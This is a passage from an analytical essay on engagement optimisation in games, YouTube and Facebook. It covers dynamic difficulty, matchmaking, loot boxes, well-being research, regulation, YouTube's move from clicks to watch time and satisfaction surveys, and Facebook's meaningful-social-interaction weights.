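The 1 counts the round about to start. The algorithm begins at the last level, where no rounds remain, and works backwards, so it has already calculated the two future values when it needs them. Because the formula is linear in w, the best setting is always one of the extremes. The player gets the easiest available board if winning leads to more future rounds, after allowing for quitting, and the hardest otherwise.

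Suppose a player who keeps playing can expect 40 more rounds after moving to the next level and 42 after retrying this one. If 2% of players quit after winning and 6% after losing, the expected number of further rounds is 0.98 × 40 = 39.2 after a win and 0.94 × 42 = 39.5 after a loss, so the algorithm picks the hardest board. After many failed attempts, the chance of quitting after a loss might rise to 12%. The expected number after a loss then falls to 37, and the algorithm switches to the easiest board.

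The algorithm helps people who are about to give up, but it may hold back those willing to try again. Xue and colleagues consider the second effect useful, because targeting the number of rounds played stops the algorithm from rushing people to the end of the game.

Players couldn't see the difficulty being adjusted. Each round started from one of 100 random arrangements of the board, which the system picked at random from the five that best suited its target. On one level, players won 15% of attempts on the hardest arrangement and 75% on the easiest. Xue and colleagues wanted the adjustment to be invisible because players who notice they are getting help feel less accomplished when they win.

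In the live test, a control group got random boards. Players with adjusted boards played 4.4–7.9% more rounds and spent 4.4–9.0% more time in the game, depending on the phone's operating system and the phase of the test. The gain held steady for more than three months in the last phase. In-game spending didn't change significantly, perhaps because the players the system kept from quitting were unlikely to pay.

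This is good evidence that hidden difficulty changes can increase play. But the test compared rounds, minutes and revenue, not enjoyment. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, it can't show whether players found the game more interesting or just harder to stop playing.

*Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) describes a study of a similar system in a similar game, with more than 300,000 players over 12 weeks. Players at high risk of quitting got progressively easier puzzles, while a holdout group's puzzles stayed the same. Players bought less during the easier rounds because they needed less paid help, but they stayed longer and spent more overall.

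Players spent much of the extra money on getting past "gates". Every 20 levels from level 40 onwards, this game makes players wait five days or pay about a dollar. They also have five lives, lose one for each failed attempt and get one back every half hour. When the puzzles are easier, more players reach the next gate, and they reach it sooner.

### What studios are known to use

Xue and colleagues wrote that EA had used their system in several games. In *Fair Play and Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, EA acknowledges a patent on the technology but says it was never in *FIFA*, *Madden* or *NHL*. A class action in November 2020 alleged that EA was secretly weakening players' footballers in *FIFA* to push people into buying packs of new ones, according to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*. The plaintiffs dropped the case after EA gave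 them technical information and access to its engineers.

There is less published evidence that games use engagement-optimised matchmaking. Chen and colleagues reported a simulation, not a launch. *EnMatch*, a later paper by Wang, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company NetEase, presents another method for raising engagement, so the interest wasn't confined to EA. Players can't tell from their own results whether a game is giving them easy wins. Activision points out that about 3% of players would lose five matches in a row even if every match were a coin toss.

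Other studios say that fairness is their matchmaking target. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CHAMP*, describe a live system for a large team game. It first gathers ten players with similar ratings, then considers different ways to divide them into teams and positions. For each arrangement that suits the players' preferred positions, it predicts one team's chance of winning, ŷ, and scores the fairness as

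1 − 2 × |ŷ − 0.5|

The system scores an even match 1 and a 60–40 match 0.8, and picks the match with the highest score. In live tests it cut one measure of early one-sidedness, based on kills in the first five minutes, by up to 20.73% among lower-ranked players. Its predecessor, *CUPID* (2024), aimed for fairness and used engagement as a check. *CUPID* tracked the number of battles per player and how often people cancelled their search for a match, and found that engagement improved.

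The most detailed account from a Western studio is Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024), about the shooting game *Call of Duty*. The game's matchmaker prioritises connection quality, then waiting time, with skill among the lesser factors. In early 2024 Activision loosened the skill limits for half of its North American players. After a month, fewer players in every skill group were returning within 14 days, except in the top tenth, where more were. Eighty per cent of players became more likely to quit mid-match.

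Activision has an interest in defending its matchmaking, and it described the change in how many players returned as seemingly small. Still, the result seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' claim that fair matches aren't best for engagement. Both could be true, because Activision compared stricter with looser skill matching, while the EA simulation compared skill matching with a system that also took losing streaks into account.

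Activision also considered more than retention. When it tightened the skill limits further, 90% of players became less likely to quit matches, but highly skilled players had a worse time, so it decided against the change.

Players then asked for skill to count less in matchmaking. In October 2025, after a popular trial, the developer Treyarch made matchmaking with minimal regard for skill the default in *Black Ops 7*, as GamesRadar's *Activision finally gives in and confirms Call of Duty Black Ops 7* (2025) reported. At launch, only one playlist gave skill an important role, according to Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025). Going by the 2024 test, most players should return less under such a system. Players may not know what keeps them playing. Or the most vocal players may be the skilled ones, who did better when Activision loosened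 the limits, so a studio that follows stated preferences needs to check whose they are.

An average increase can also hide declines among some players. Mobile Dev Memo's *Getting ML-Based App Personalization Right* describes a field experiment that placed keen newcomers to a mobile game in its most active teams. Rounds played rose by 12% and revenue per new user by 3%, but the less engaged teams became even less engaged.

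### Timers, streaks and random prizes

Many techniques for bringing players back need no machine learning. In a master's thesis, Kamari identifies periodic gifts and limited-time content as key retention mechanisms in mobile games. A daily gift is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law, since it raises day-1 and day-7 retention almost by definition when collecting it counts as a return.

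How much a timer intrudes on a player's life depends on its details. *Timer Toxicities* (Zvi, 2019) lists twelve of them from a player's point of view. A reward that resets at midnight can be collected at any time of day, but if a reward becomes available 24 hours after it was last collected, collecting it an hour late today makes it available an hour later tomorrow.

Several timers together increase the pressure to check in. If one resource refills every two hours and another every three, a player who wants to waste nothing has to check in at hours 2, 3, 4 and 6. Streaks add to the pressure because one missed day can wipe out weeks of progress towards a large reward. So does competition, because players who miss a check-in can fall behind rivals who log in on time.

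Zvi observes that most of this would be easy to fix. A game could let players queue their next few actions, as many strategy games do, but he argues that this would be "solving the player's problem, not the game's problem". His essay is one experienced player's analysis, with no data on how many people rearrange their days around a timer. But he describes the mechanisms clearly enough that a studio could test each one separately.

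B. F. Skinner's experiments with pigeons and rats showed that animals respond persistently when a reward comes after an unpredictable number of responses. Random item drops in games follow a similar schedule. With loot boxes, players also pay for the random prize, either directly or through a virtual currency.

The randomness also hides what a particular item costs. Suppose boxes sell for $2 and 1% of them contain a sought-after character. Getting the character takes 100 boxes on average, or $200, but about 37% of people who buy 100 boxes still won't have it.

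*Needs, Passions and Loot Boxes* (2023) puts Activision's in-game revenue at $5.1 billion in 2021, or 61% of its income, although not all of that came from random prizes. It also cites research finding that 56% of mobile games with loot boxes were rated suitable for seven-year-olds. More recently, Kamari found that loot boxes were in relative decline as studios combined several ways of charging.

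### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Problem gambling is gambling that disrupts a person's life, and researchers measure it with standard questionnaires. In *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (2018), Zendle and Cairns surveyed more than 7,000 gamers and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Later surveys repeatedly found the same pattern. Garea and colleagues (2021) combined 15 studies and estimated a correlation of about 0.26, which means that differences in one measure statistically account for about 7% of the differences in the other.

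This link is modest but consistent, and it has at least three possible explanations. Loot boxes may lead people into gambling, people with gambling problems may be drawn to loot boxes, or some trait such as impulsiveness may encourage both. Most of the surveys questioned people only once and relied on what they remembered spending, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

Brooks and Clark followed young adults for six months. Among those who didn't gamble at the start, people who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have begun gambling by the end. This order of events fits the explanation that loot boxes lead people to gamble, but an impulsive person might have taken up both and started with loot boxes.

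If people with gambling problems spend more on the random prizes in loot boxes, a system that optimises revenue per player will learn to favour whatever appeals to those players. This is troubling for a studio even if loot boxes do not cause gambling problems.

### Gaming disorder, and whether hours matter

The World Health Organization (WHO) added gaming disorder to its International Classification of Diseases in 2019, and the new edition took effect in 2022. The diagnosis requires impaired control over gaming, growing priority for gaming over other activities, and continued play despite harm. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally last at least twelve months, so long hours alone don't qualify.

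In 2017, Aarseth and colleagues opposed the proposed diagnosis, arguing that the evidence was poor and that the criteria relied too heavily on those for drug use and gambling. They feared that doctors would treat gaming as the illness when it was a way of coping with depression or anxiety, and that the label would stigmatise healthy players. Supporters replied that clinics were already seeing people who needed treatment and that a diagnosis would help them get it. Both sides can accept that some people lose control of their play, but they disagree over whether gaming is the cause and whether it needs its own diagnosis.

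Estimates of the prevalence of gaming disorder depend heavily on the questionnaire and the sample. A 2021 review by Stevens and colleagues put it at about 3% worldwide, and about 2% in studies with more rigorous sampling.

Researchers have tested whether players in general have lower well-being the more they play. Early studies asked people how much they played, but many people report this inaccurately. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) instead used play records from the companies. Among 3,274 players of *Animal Crossing* or *Plants vs. Zombies*, those who played more reported slightly higher well-being.

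The result couldn't show cause and effect, so the team followed 38,935 players of seven games for six weeks. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (2022) found almost no effect in either direction. The researchers estimated that a typical player would need to play about ten more hours a day to notice a difference in well-being.

Japanese shops used lotteries to allocate scarce consoles between 2020 and 2022, creating a natural experiment. Egami and colleagues (2024) compared lottery winners with losers and found that owning a console improved mental well-being. The study took place during the pandemic, when people had fewer other things to do.

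In 2025 Ballou and colleagues reported on 703 American adults whose logged play on the Nintendo Switch totalled more than 140,000 hours. Well-being was predicted by how much value people felt they got from their gaming, but not by how many hours they had played over the previous two weeks, month or year. This may be because happier people think better of how they spend their time.

These results seem to weaken one argument against optimising for engagement, that it harms ordinary players by making them play longer. EA's difficulty system increased playing time by at most 9%, about five minutes for someone who plays an hour a day. Nothing in the logged-play studies suggests that five more minutes would harm an ordinary player.

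But the studies' participants were volunteers, and people who had lost control of their gaming may have been less likely to respond. An average effect near zero is also compatible with serious harm to 2% of players. Finally, the studies measured how long people played, not how the games were designed, and an hour in *Animal Crossing* may have quite different effects from an hour spent waiting for timers and buying loot boxes.

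### Limits, ratings and lawsuits

China limited playing time directly. From November 2019 it restricted people under 18 to 90 minutes of online play a day, or three hours on public holidays. In 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 in the evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play records in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023). Heavy play didn't fall after China's 2019 rule limiting minors' playtime. Accounts became slightly more likely to show heavy play, but the researchers considered the increase too small to be meaningful. The study casts doubt on any large effect across all players, but the records didn't include players' ages, so a fall among minors could have gone undetected.

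Rules on loot boxes vary by country. Belgium's gambling regulator declared paid ones illegal in 2018, but Leon Xiao found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there still sold random rewards. In 2022 the Netherlands' highest administrative court overturned a €10 million penalty against EA over loot boxes. Since September 2024 Australia has rated new games with paid loot boxes at least M, meaning they are not recommended for children under 15.

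Brazil has gone further with a law, signed in September 2025 and in effect since March 2026, that prohibits loot boxes in games aimed at minors or likely to be used by them. PEGI, the rating body for most of Europe, has new criteria for games submitted from June 2026. Paid random items normally lead to a rating of 16, and rewards for coming back regularly lead to a 7, which rises to 12 if the game punishes players for staying away. Zvi had drawn much the same distinction between forgiving and punishing timers.

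American regulators have mostly brought cases over deception and sales to children. In 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million over claims by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that confusing buttons in *Fortnite* led players to buy things by accident. In January 2025 the publisher of *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million and not to sell loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent, after the FTC accused it of misleading players about the odds and cost of prizes. New York's attorney general sued Valve, the maker of *Counter-Strike*, in February 2026, alleging that its loot boxes are illegal gambling.

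Plaintiffs in private lawsuits make the broader claim that games are addictive by design. A Quebec court allowed a class action over *Fortnite* to proceed in 2022, and families in the United States have sued companies including Epic, Activision and Roblox. Plaintiffs generally have to show that the design caused the harm, and the surveys and logged-play studies can't show that for any individual child. The FTC didn't have to show this in its cases, because a misleading price or button is unlawful regardless of how long anyone plays.

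### What designers could aim for instead

One alternative is to ask players whether they had fun. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier system for the shooter *Ghost Recon Online* that learned to predict enjoyment from players' feedback after each match, but they doubt that a studio could collect enough feedback.

Activision checks which of its automatic measures agree with player surveys, so that it can rely on fewer survey answers. Players who report less fun tend to be those who quit matches or play in very one-sided ones, so the studio can track quits and one-sided scores in every match. These measures are still proxies for fun. A matchmaker tuned hard to reduce quitting could do so by penalising players who leave, without making matches any more fun.

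Ballou and colleagues' result suggests asking players instead whether the time was worth it. Someone may enjoy each round of a puzzle game and still regret spending the evening on it. An item-level survey after a session could detect this regret, although answers given a day later might be more useful than answers given just after a win.

Studios could also keep the target and restrict the methods used to reach it. They could reset rewards at a fixed hour, let players store what they miss and queue actions in advance, and never take away progress for absence. Studios could make these changes without measuring well-being, but some would probably reduce daily log-ins, and a team judged on retention would have to accept the drop.

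A game that ends is the hardest case for a team trying to keep people playing. Zvi was willing to play a game about making paperclips because he knew it would end. It distracted him badly for a few days and then became a good memory, but a studio measuring retention on day 30 would count him as a lost player.

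## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

YouTube has changed its recommender's target several times since 2011, mostly because the old target promoted videos the company didn't want to promote. It started with clicks, moved to minutes watched, and later added survey answers and quality scores. Its engineers described the ranking system in papers from 2016 and 2019. YouTube no longer uses either version, but the papers explain what each target favoured.

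### From clicks to minutes

Until 2012 YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, explained the problem in a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*. For example, someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. The next suggestion is another fan. The viewer keeps clicking, and a system that counts clicks records each one as a success.

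In March 2012 YouTube began to favour suggestions that kept people watching, and it later extended the change to search (*YouTube search, now optimized for time watched*). YouTube explained in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier" with what they have found, and that longer viewing would also bring in more revenue for video makers. Greg Linden (2023), in *Book excerpt*, quotes an email in which a YouTube vice president argued for "watch time, and only watch time" as the objective, which relies on revealed preference alone.

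Views fell by 20% immediately. YouTube reported that total viewing time rose at once, but Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported in 2012 that total time on the site had fallen, while the average view had lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. The two accounts may cover different months or measure different things. But if views drop by 20%, the average view has to lengthen by 25% to keep total time level, and in Softpedia's figures it lengthened by only 17%.

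YouTube said that watch time rose by 50% a year after the switch, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. The company set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, more than seven times the 2012 level of about 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day. It reached that goal, and credited recommendations with 70% of viewing time.

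Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to decide how to pay staff and how to build the recommender. Watch time was therefore a target at several levels, from the company's goals to the ranking formula.

### How the 2016 system predicted watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a two-stage system. One neural network narrows millions of videos down to a few hundred, using what people with similar histories have watched. A second network scores each of these from many inputs, such as how many videos the user has watched from the same channel and whether the user ignored this video the last time it appeared. The score is an estimate of how many minutes the user will watch if YouTube shows them the video's thumbnail. It is usually far below a minute, because most people don't click.

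The engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events. An ordinary version would learn the odds of a click, meaning clicks divided by non-clicks. YouTube's version weights each click by the time that the person then spent watching, and counts each non-click once. The odds it learns are

odds = total minutes watched ÷ number of showings without a click

Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for 25 minutes each, or 500 minutes in total. The odds are 500/980, or 0.51, and the true average is 500/1,000, or 0.50 minutes per showing. The two are close because clicks are rare. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022), which gives the same derivation, puts YouTube's click rate at about 1%.

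The invented figures below show how the choice between clicks and minutes changes the ranking.

| Video | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Minutes watched per click | Minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Three-minute repair guide | 60 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Long gaming video | 20 | 25 | 0.50 |

Ranking by clicks puts the video with the misleading thumbnail first and the gaming video last, and ranking by minutes watched reverses the order. Ranking by minutes deals with clickbait but favours longer videos. However useful the repair guide is, each click on it adds at most three minutes of watch time, so about 17% of people would have to click on it, instead of 6%, for it to match the gaming video.

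YouTube told creators in 2012 that padding their videos might not help, because bored viewers leave. That is a reasonable answer to padding, but it doesn't help the repair guide, which is short because the repair doesn't take long to explain.

The 2016 formula counts minutes on the video itself, but in 2012 YouTube said that it also considered the views that came afterwards. Counting those later views favours series. Suppose 4% of people click on a ten-minute film and 4% click on the first episode of a series with ten-minute episodes. If only the first video counts, each yields 0.4 minutes per showing. If later views count too, and the film's viewers leave while 60% of the series' viewers go on after each episode, the series averages 2.5 episodes per click and yields one minute per showing.

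As in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, watch time doesn't show whether those viewers stayed out of interest. Covington and colleagues acknowledged that YouTube rarely learns whether users were satisfied and has to rely on noisy signals.

### Adding survey answers

To illustrate the problem with counting minutes watched, Goodrow said he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. Few people answer, so the company trained a model to predict how everyone else would have rated the videos. YouTube keeps some real ratings out of the training data to check the predictions.

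*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system that makes several predictions about each candidate video. Some concern engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and others concern satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. A single network makes all the predictions, but it can use different parts for each, since what predicts a click may not predict a good rating. To rank the videos, the system multiplies the predictions together, using weights that engineers tune by hand.

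Zhao and colleagues don't print the formula. One plausible version is

score = (predicted minutes)ᵃ × (predicted stars)ᵇ

Suppose one video is predicted to get 10 minutes of watch time and a 2.5-star rating, and another 6 minutes and 4.5 stars. If both weights are 1, the scores are 25 and 27, and the better-rated video ranks first. If the engineers lower b, the rating's weight, to 0.5, the scores become 15.8 and 12.7, and the video with the longer watch time ranks first. Somebody at YouTube therefore has to decide how much watch time to trade for a higher rating.

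In live tests the new network increased time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%. Making the older network larger also raised both measures, time spent by 0.1% and ratings by 1.89%. A better predictor can therefore improve both at once. Because the older network already predicted both engagement and satisfaction, the tests don't show what viewers gained, or what YouTube lost, when the company first gave satisfaction any weight.

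Zhao and colleagues also addressed a feedback loop in the training data. People click on the top suggestion partly because it is at the top, so a model that learns from those clicks will tend to put the same video there again. The team trained a small separate network to estimate the effect of position and removed that effect when ranking, and time spent rose by 0.24%.

Viewers rate one video at a time, so star ratings, like ratings of single rounds of a game, can miss regret about a whole evening. That regret is closer to the complaints about compulsive use behind the 2026 verdict against YouTube.

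### Demoting videos that people watch

Viewers can also be satisfied with something false. Goodrow's example was a video claiming that the Earth is flat. A viewer might rate it highly, but YouTube still wouldn't want to recommend it. The company uses quality scores for such cases, and these can override both engagement and survey results.

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and began to demote them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Goodrow's account that when the company demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Goodrow's 2021 post reports a 0.5% gain over two and a half months, apparently for the same change.

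As with Facebook's quality scores, a short launch test would probably have counted against the demotion. Watch time may have recovered later because people came back more often once the trash was gone, or because the recommender needed time to find good replacements. Either way, the recovery doesn't show that watch time was the wrong measure. It was a misleading guide to the demotion after three weeks and an acceptable one after three months, so the problem here was that YouTube measured it too soon. A demotion that improved what people saw but permanently reduced watch time would have tested the company's priorities more severely.

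In 2019 YouTube also began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules but don't break them. Human evaluators rate videos for accuracy, deception, intolerance and potential harm, and YouTube trains a classifier to reproduce their ratings. YouTube reported a 70% drop in the time Americans spent on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube itself decided what counted as borderline and measured the drop, and the figure excludes viewing by subscribers, who are the most likely audience.

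### Did the watch-time target lead viewers to extremes?

Critics said the watch-time target led people from ordinary videos to extreme ones. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, wrote a program that followed the site's recommendations from video to video. Using his data, the Guardian reported that before the 2016 American election YouTube was six times more likely to recommend videos that helped Donald Trump than ones that helped his opponent. BuzzFeed reporters started from a public-television clip about Congress and reached an anti-immigrant video from a designated hate group in nine clicks. Linden collects these reports and blames the engagement target for these results.

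They show that the recommender could lead to such videos, but not how often real viewers ended up there, because a program that clicks on whatever comes next doesn't behave like a typical viewer. Lopsided recommendations may also reflect a lopsided supply of videos or outside manipulation. The Guardian found that bot networks had promoted many of the pro-Trump videos.

YouTube replied in 2021 that borderline videos aren't more engaging than others on average, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than round-earth ones. This only partly answers the charge, because an unpopular video can still hold the attention of the particular person a personalised system shows it to. YouTube's stronger argument is that many advertisers avoid borderline videos, so each view of one is a lost chance to sell an advertisement.

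Studies of real viewers gave the charge much less support than the early reports had. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined surveys and browsing data from 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group who already held strong racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist channels. They often subscribed to those channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for such videos, and rarely followed them when they did.

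The data come from after the 2019 demotion, which the researchers suggest may explain the result, so the study can't rule out a problem with the 2016 recommender. An earlier study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) used American browsing records from 2016 to 2019 and also found that people's political viewing on YouTube mostly matched what they read elsewhere on the web. But browsing records don't show which videos YouTube offered them.

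*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) separates the recommender's effect from users' own choices more directly. Researchers trained bots on real people's viewing histories, then had the bots follow recommendations instead of the choices those people went on to make. On average, the bots' viewing ended up less partisan than the people's, and the recommender had a moderating effect on heavy partisans.

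*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) complicates this without overturning it. Chandio and Nithyanand surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and again a year later, asking whether they would support illegal or violent action for their views on issues such as abortion and immigration. They also had the participants' YouTube histories for that year. They compared 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with 286 whose views had changed little. The first group watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more grievance language.

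This is an association in a small group, and the study has no record of what YouTube recommended. Over the year, anger and grievance fell in what people who became more extreme watched, while anger rose somewhat in what the others watched. That fits poorly with the idea that the recommender serves ever angrier videos. Chandio and Nithyanand found that changes in what channels produced tended to come before changes in what people watched, though for anger, influence ran both ways in the more extreme group. If creators make angrier videos because their audiences reward them, a study that examines only the recommender will miss part of the effect of engagement.

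The newest audit, *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026), examined what YouTube recommends when it has no viewing history to draw on. During the 2022 French presidential campaign, automated browsers opened YouTube's French news section more than 12,000 times. Each time, the browser picked a video at random and let autoplay choose the next four. The researchers recorded 1.31 million recommendations. Over the five videos, recommendations for television, radio, press and online news outlets fell by 28.6%, while those for YouTube's own creators and politicians rose by 27.5%.

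Among politicians' videos, the far left and far right received nearly all the recommendations.

| Politicians' affiliation | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Far left | 444,116 |
| Far right | 150,927 |
| Centre | 643 |
| Moderate left | 480 |
| Moderate right | 292 |

The sizes may be unreliable, because politicians' videos are supposed to be a subset of content from YouTube's own creators, but the paper's other figures imply at most about 325,000 recommendations for that whole category. The gap between the extremes and the centre is still too wide for this inconsistency to reverse it.

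Figeac and colleagues attribute the pattern to engagement-driven ranking, but they didn't measure engagement, and they acknowledge that they can't tell from their design whether YouTube amplified these politicians or reflected what was available. The 1,000 most recommended sources included only two centrist political channels and five from the moderate left. The "far left" label covers Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who went on to win 22% of the vote, so it doesn't mean fringe here. The imbalance was present at the first step and grew only slightly, so even this critical audit doesn't show viewers moving gradually towards extremes.

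Recent audits of Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, found that recommendations moved away from politics. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started from videos about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election and followed the recommendations. Within a few steps, political content fell sharply and entertainment replaced it. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) compared still images and captions along chains of recommendations and also found that topics drifted, with different patterns for politically sensitive subjects. One might expect a system that optimises engagement to drift towards entertainment, but a decision to recommend less politics would have the same effect.

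The case against watch time therefore looks weaker on radicalisation than on video length, clickbait and viewers' regret. People could reach extreme videos on YouTube, and some watched them, but the studies give little sign that recommendations gave the typical viewer a taste for them.

### What YouTube says it optimises now

In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, described the objective as long-term value to the user, judged by whether people return and feel that the site gave them something of value. PPC Land reported the interview, which YouTube's own creator liaison conducted. Beaupré said that no single metric indicates value well and that YouTube doesn't "want to just assume that all time is valuable". He gave the example of a viewer who keeps watching in the hope of something that never comes.

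Beaupré said that the weights YouTube gives to different signals now vary between people and change over time for the same person. Time spent may count for more on a television, and a like or dislike for more on a phone, where it takes less effort. Goodrow had told Tubefilter (2021) that the system might rely on minutes watched for one viewer and on the share of the video watched for another.

YouTube's help page for creators, *Understand your content performance*, sorts the signals into appeal (whether people choose to watch), engagement (whether they stay) and satisfaction (whether they enjoyed it). The aim is the same for Shorts and long videos, but the signals differ. In June 2026, YouTube changed one of the signals for Shorts by replacing the dislike button with a heart. This removed an easy way to express dissatisfaction in the format where viewers make the most choices per minute.

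Outsiders can check only parts of this account. They can use automated accounts to record what YouTube shows, and volunteer panels to learn what people watch, but they can't see the survey answers, the predicted ratings or the weights. Unlike X, YouTube hasn't published ranking code. Beaupré also said that longer videos and Shorts have both grown because viewers want them. But YouTube had changed its home feed in 2025 to give Shorts more room and long videos less, and PPC Land points out that nobody outside the company can separate the effect of demand from the effect of that change.

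YouTube still uses watch time. Its help page *How YouTube search works* lists watch time among the engagement signals for search. In December 2025, YouTube added a feature that lets creators test alternative titles for a video. It picks the winning title by watch time per impression, the same quantity that the 2016 system predicted.

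## Facebook: ranking by meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts likely to start conversations between friends over posts and videos that people only looked at. It called the new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. YouTube had replaced one measure of viewing with another, but Facebook chose a kind of engagement it believed was good for people, so its experience tests whether an engagement target chosen with better intentions avoids the usual problems.

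Most of what outsiders know about the formula comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to American regulators and Congress in 2021. The weights in those documents date from 2020 or earlier, and Facebook has changed its feed since.

### Why Facebook changed its feed

Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those higher up. It would also rank posts from friends and family higher, leaving less room for publishers' posts and videos. Mark Zuckerberg said research had found that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. A month earlier, Facebook had said in *Hard Questions* (2017) that it was willing to lose some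 engagement in the short term to reduce passive consumption.

Facebook also had a less public reason for the change, which was that engagement was falling. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. Users had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. A data scientist later wrote that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that professionally made video was part of the problem.

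The ethical and commercial motives could coexist. In an internal training video, one employee spoke of an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. If that is right, a company that looks far enough ahead has a commercial reason to care about users' well-being.

### How the points worked

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes the points Facebook set for the first half of 2018. A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", earned 5, as did a reshare without added text. A reply to an event invitation earned 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five words or similar units of text. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for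 strangers.

MSI was a company goal, and teams added up these points to measure their own success. The ranking formula also used MSI, favouring posts predicted to earn many points.

Facebook had little more than a month to choose the value of each type of interaction. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Analysts also studied experiments in which some users' posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts those users would write. A comment's high value therefore partly reflected how well comments kept people posting, rather than how meaningful people found them.

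Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The length rule gave a five-word insult as many points as a five-word message of condolence.

Facebook later lowered the value of emoji reactions in steps. The table shows how two posts score under three sets of weights. The reactions are invented. They all come from friends of each post's author, so they count at full value. A long comment is worth 30 points under all three sets.

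| Post | Likes | Emoji reactions | Long comments | Early 2018: every emoji 5 | 2020, before September: every emoji 1.5 | Late 2020: love 2, angry 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a new baby | 100 | 20 love | 2 | 260 | 190 | 200 |
| Angry claim about immigration | 40 | 30 angry | 3 | 280 | 175 | 130 |

The angry claim ranks first under the 2018 weights and second under both later sets. But if the argument beneath it grows from three long comments to six, the claim scores 220 even under the late 2020 weights and ranks first again. With the angry reaction's weight set to zero, that reaction no longer raises a post's score, but comments written in an argument still do.

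The closeness multiplier gave some protection by giving less weight to interactions between strangers. If strangers had supplied all the interactions on the angry claim, its 2018 score would have been 84 instead of 280. The change was meant to encourage friendly exchanges between friends, but the multiplier gave less protection against arguments between them.

### Four years of the angry reaction

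Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced the debate inside Facebook in their Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Facebook introduced emoji reactions in 2016 and made each worth five likes in 2017, reasoning that choosing an emoji takes more effort and signals a stronger response. One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and clickbait. Zuckerberg once suggested that users click "angry" to show that they disliked something, although this would bring them more such posts.

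In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction in its ranking to that of four likes. The next year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts with political or health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving different emotions different weights, but the company backed away from doing so worldwide. Some employees defended anger as a core human emotion, and one said that posts provoking it might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes.

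In 2020 Facebook cut the ranking weight of every emoji reaction to 1.5 times that of a like. In September it set the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. According to Metz, the team choosing the weight for "angry" consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

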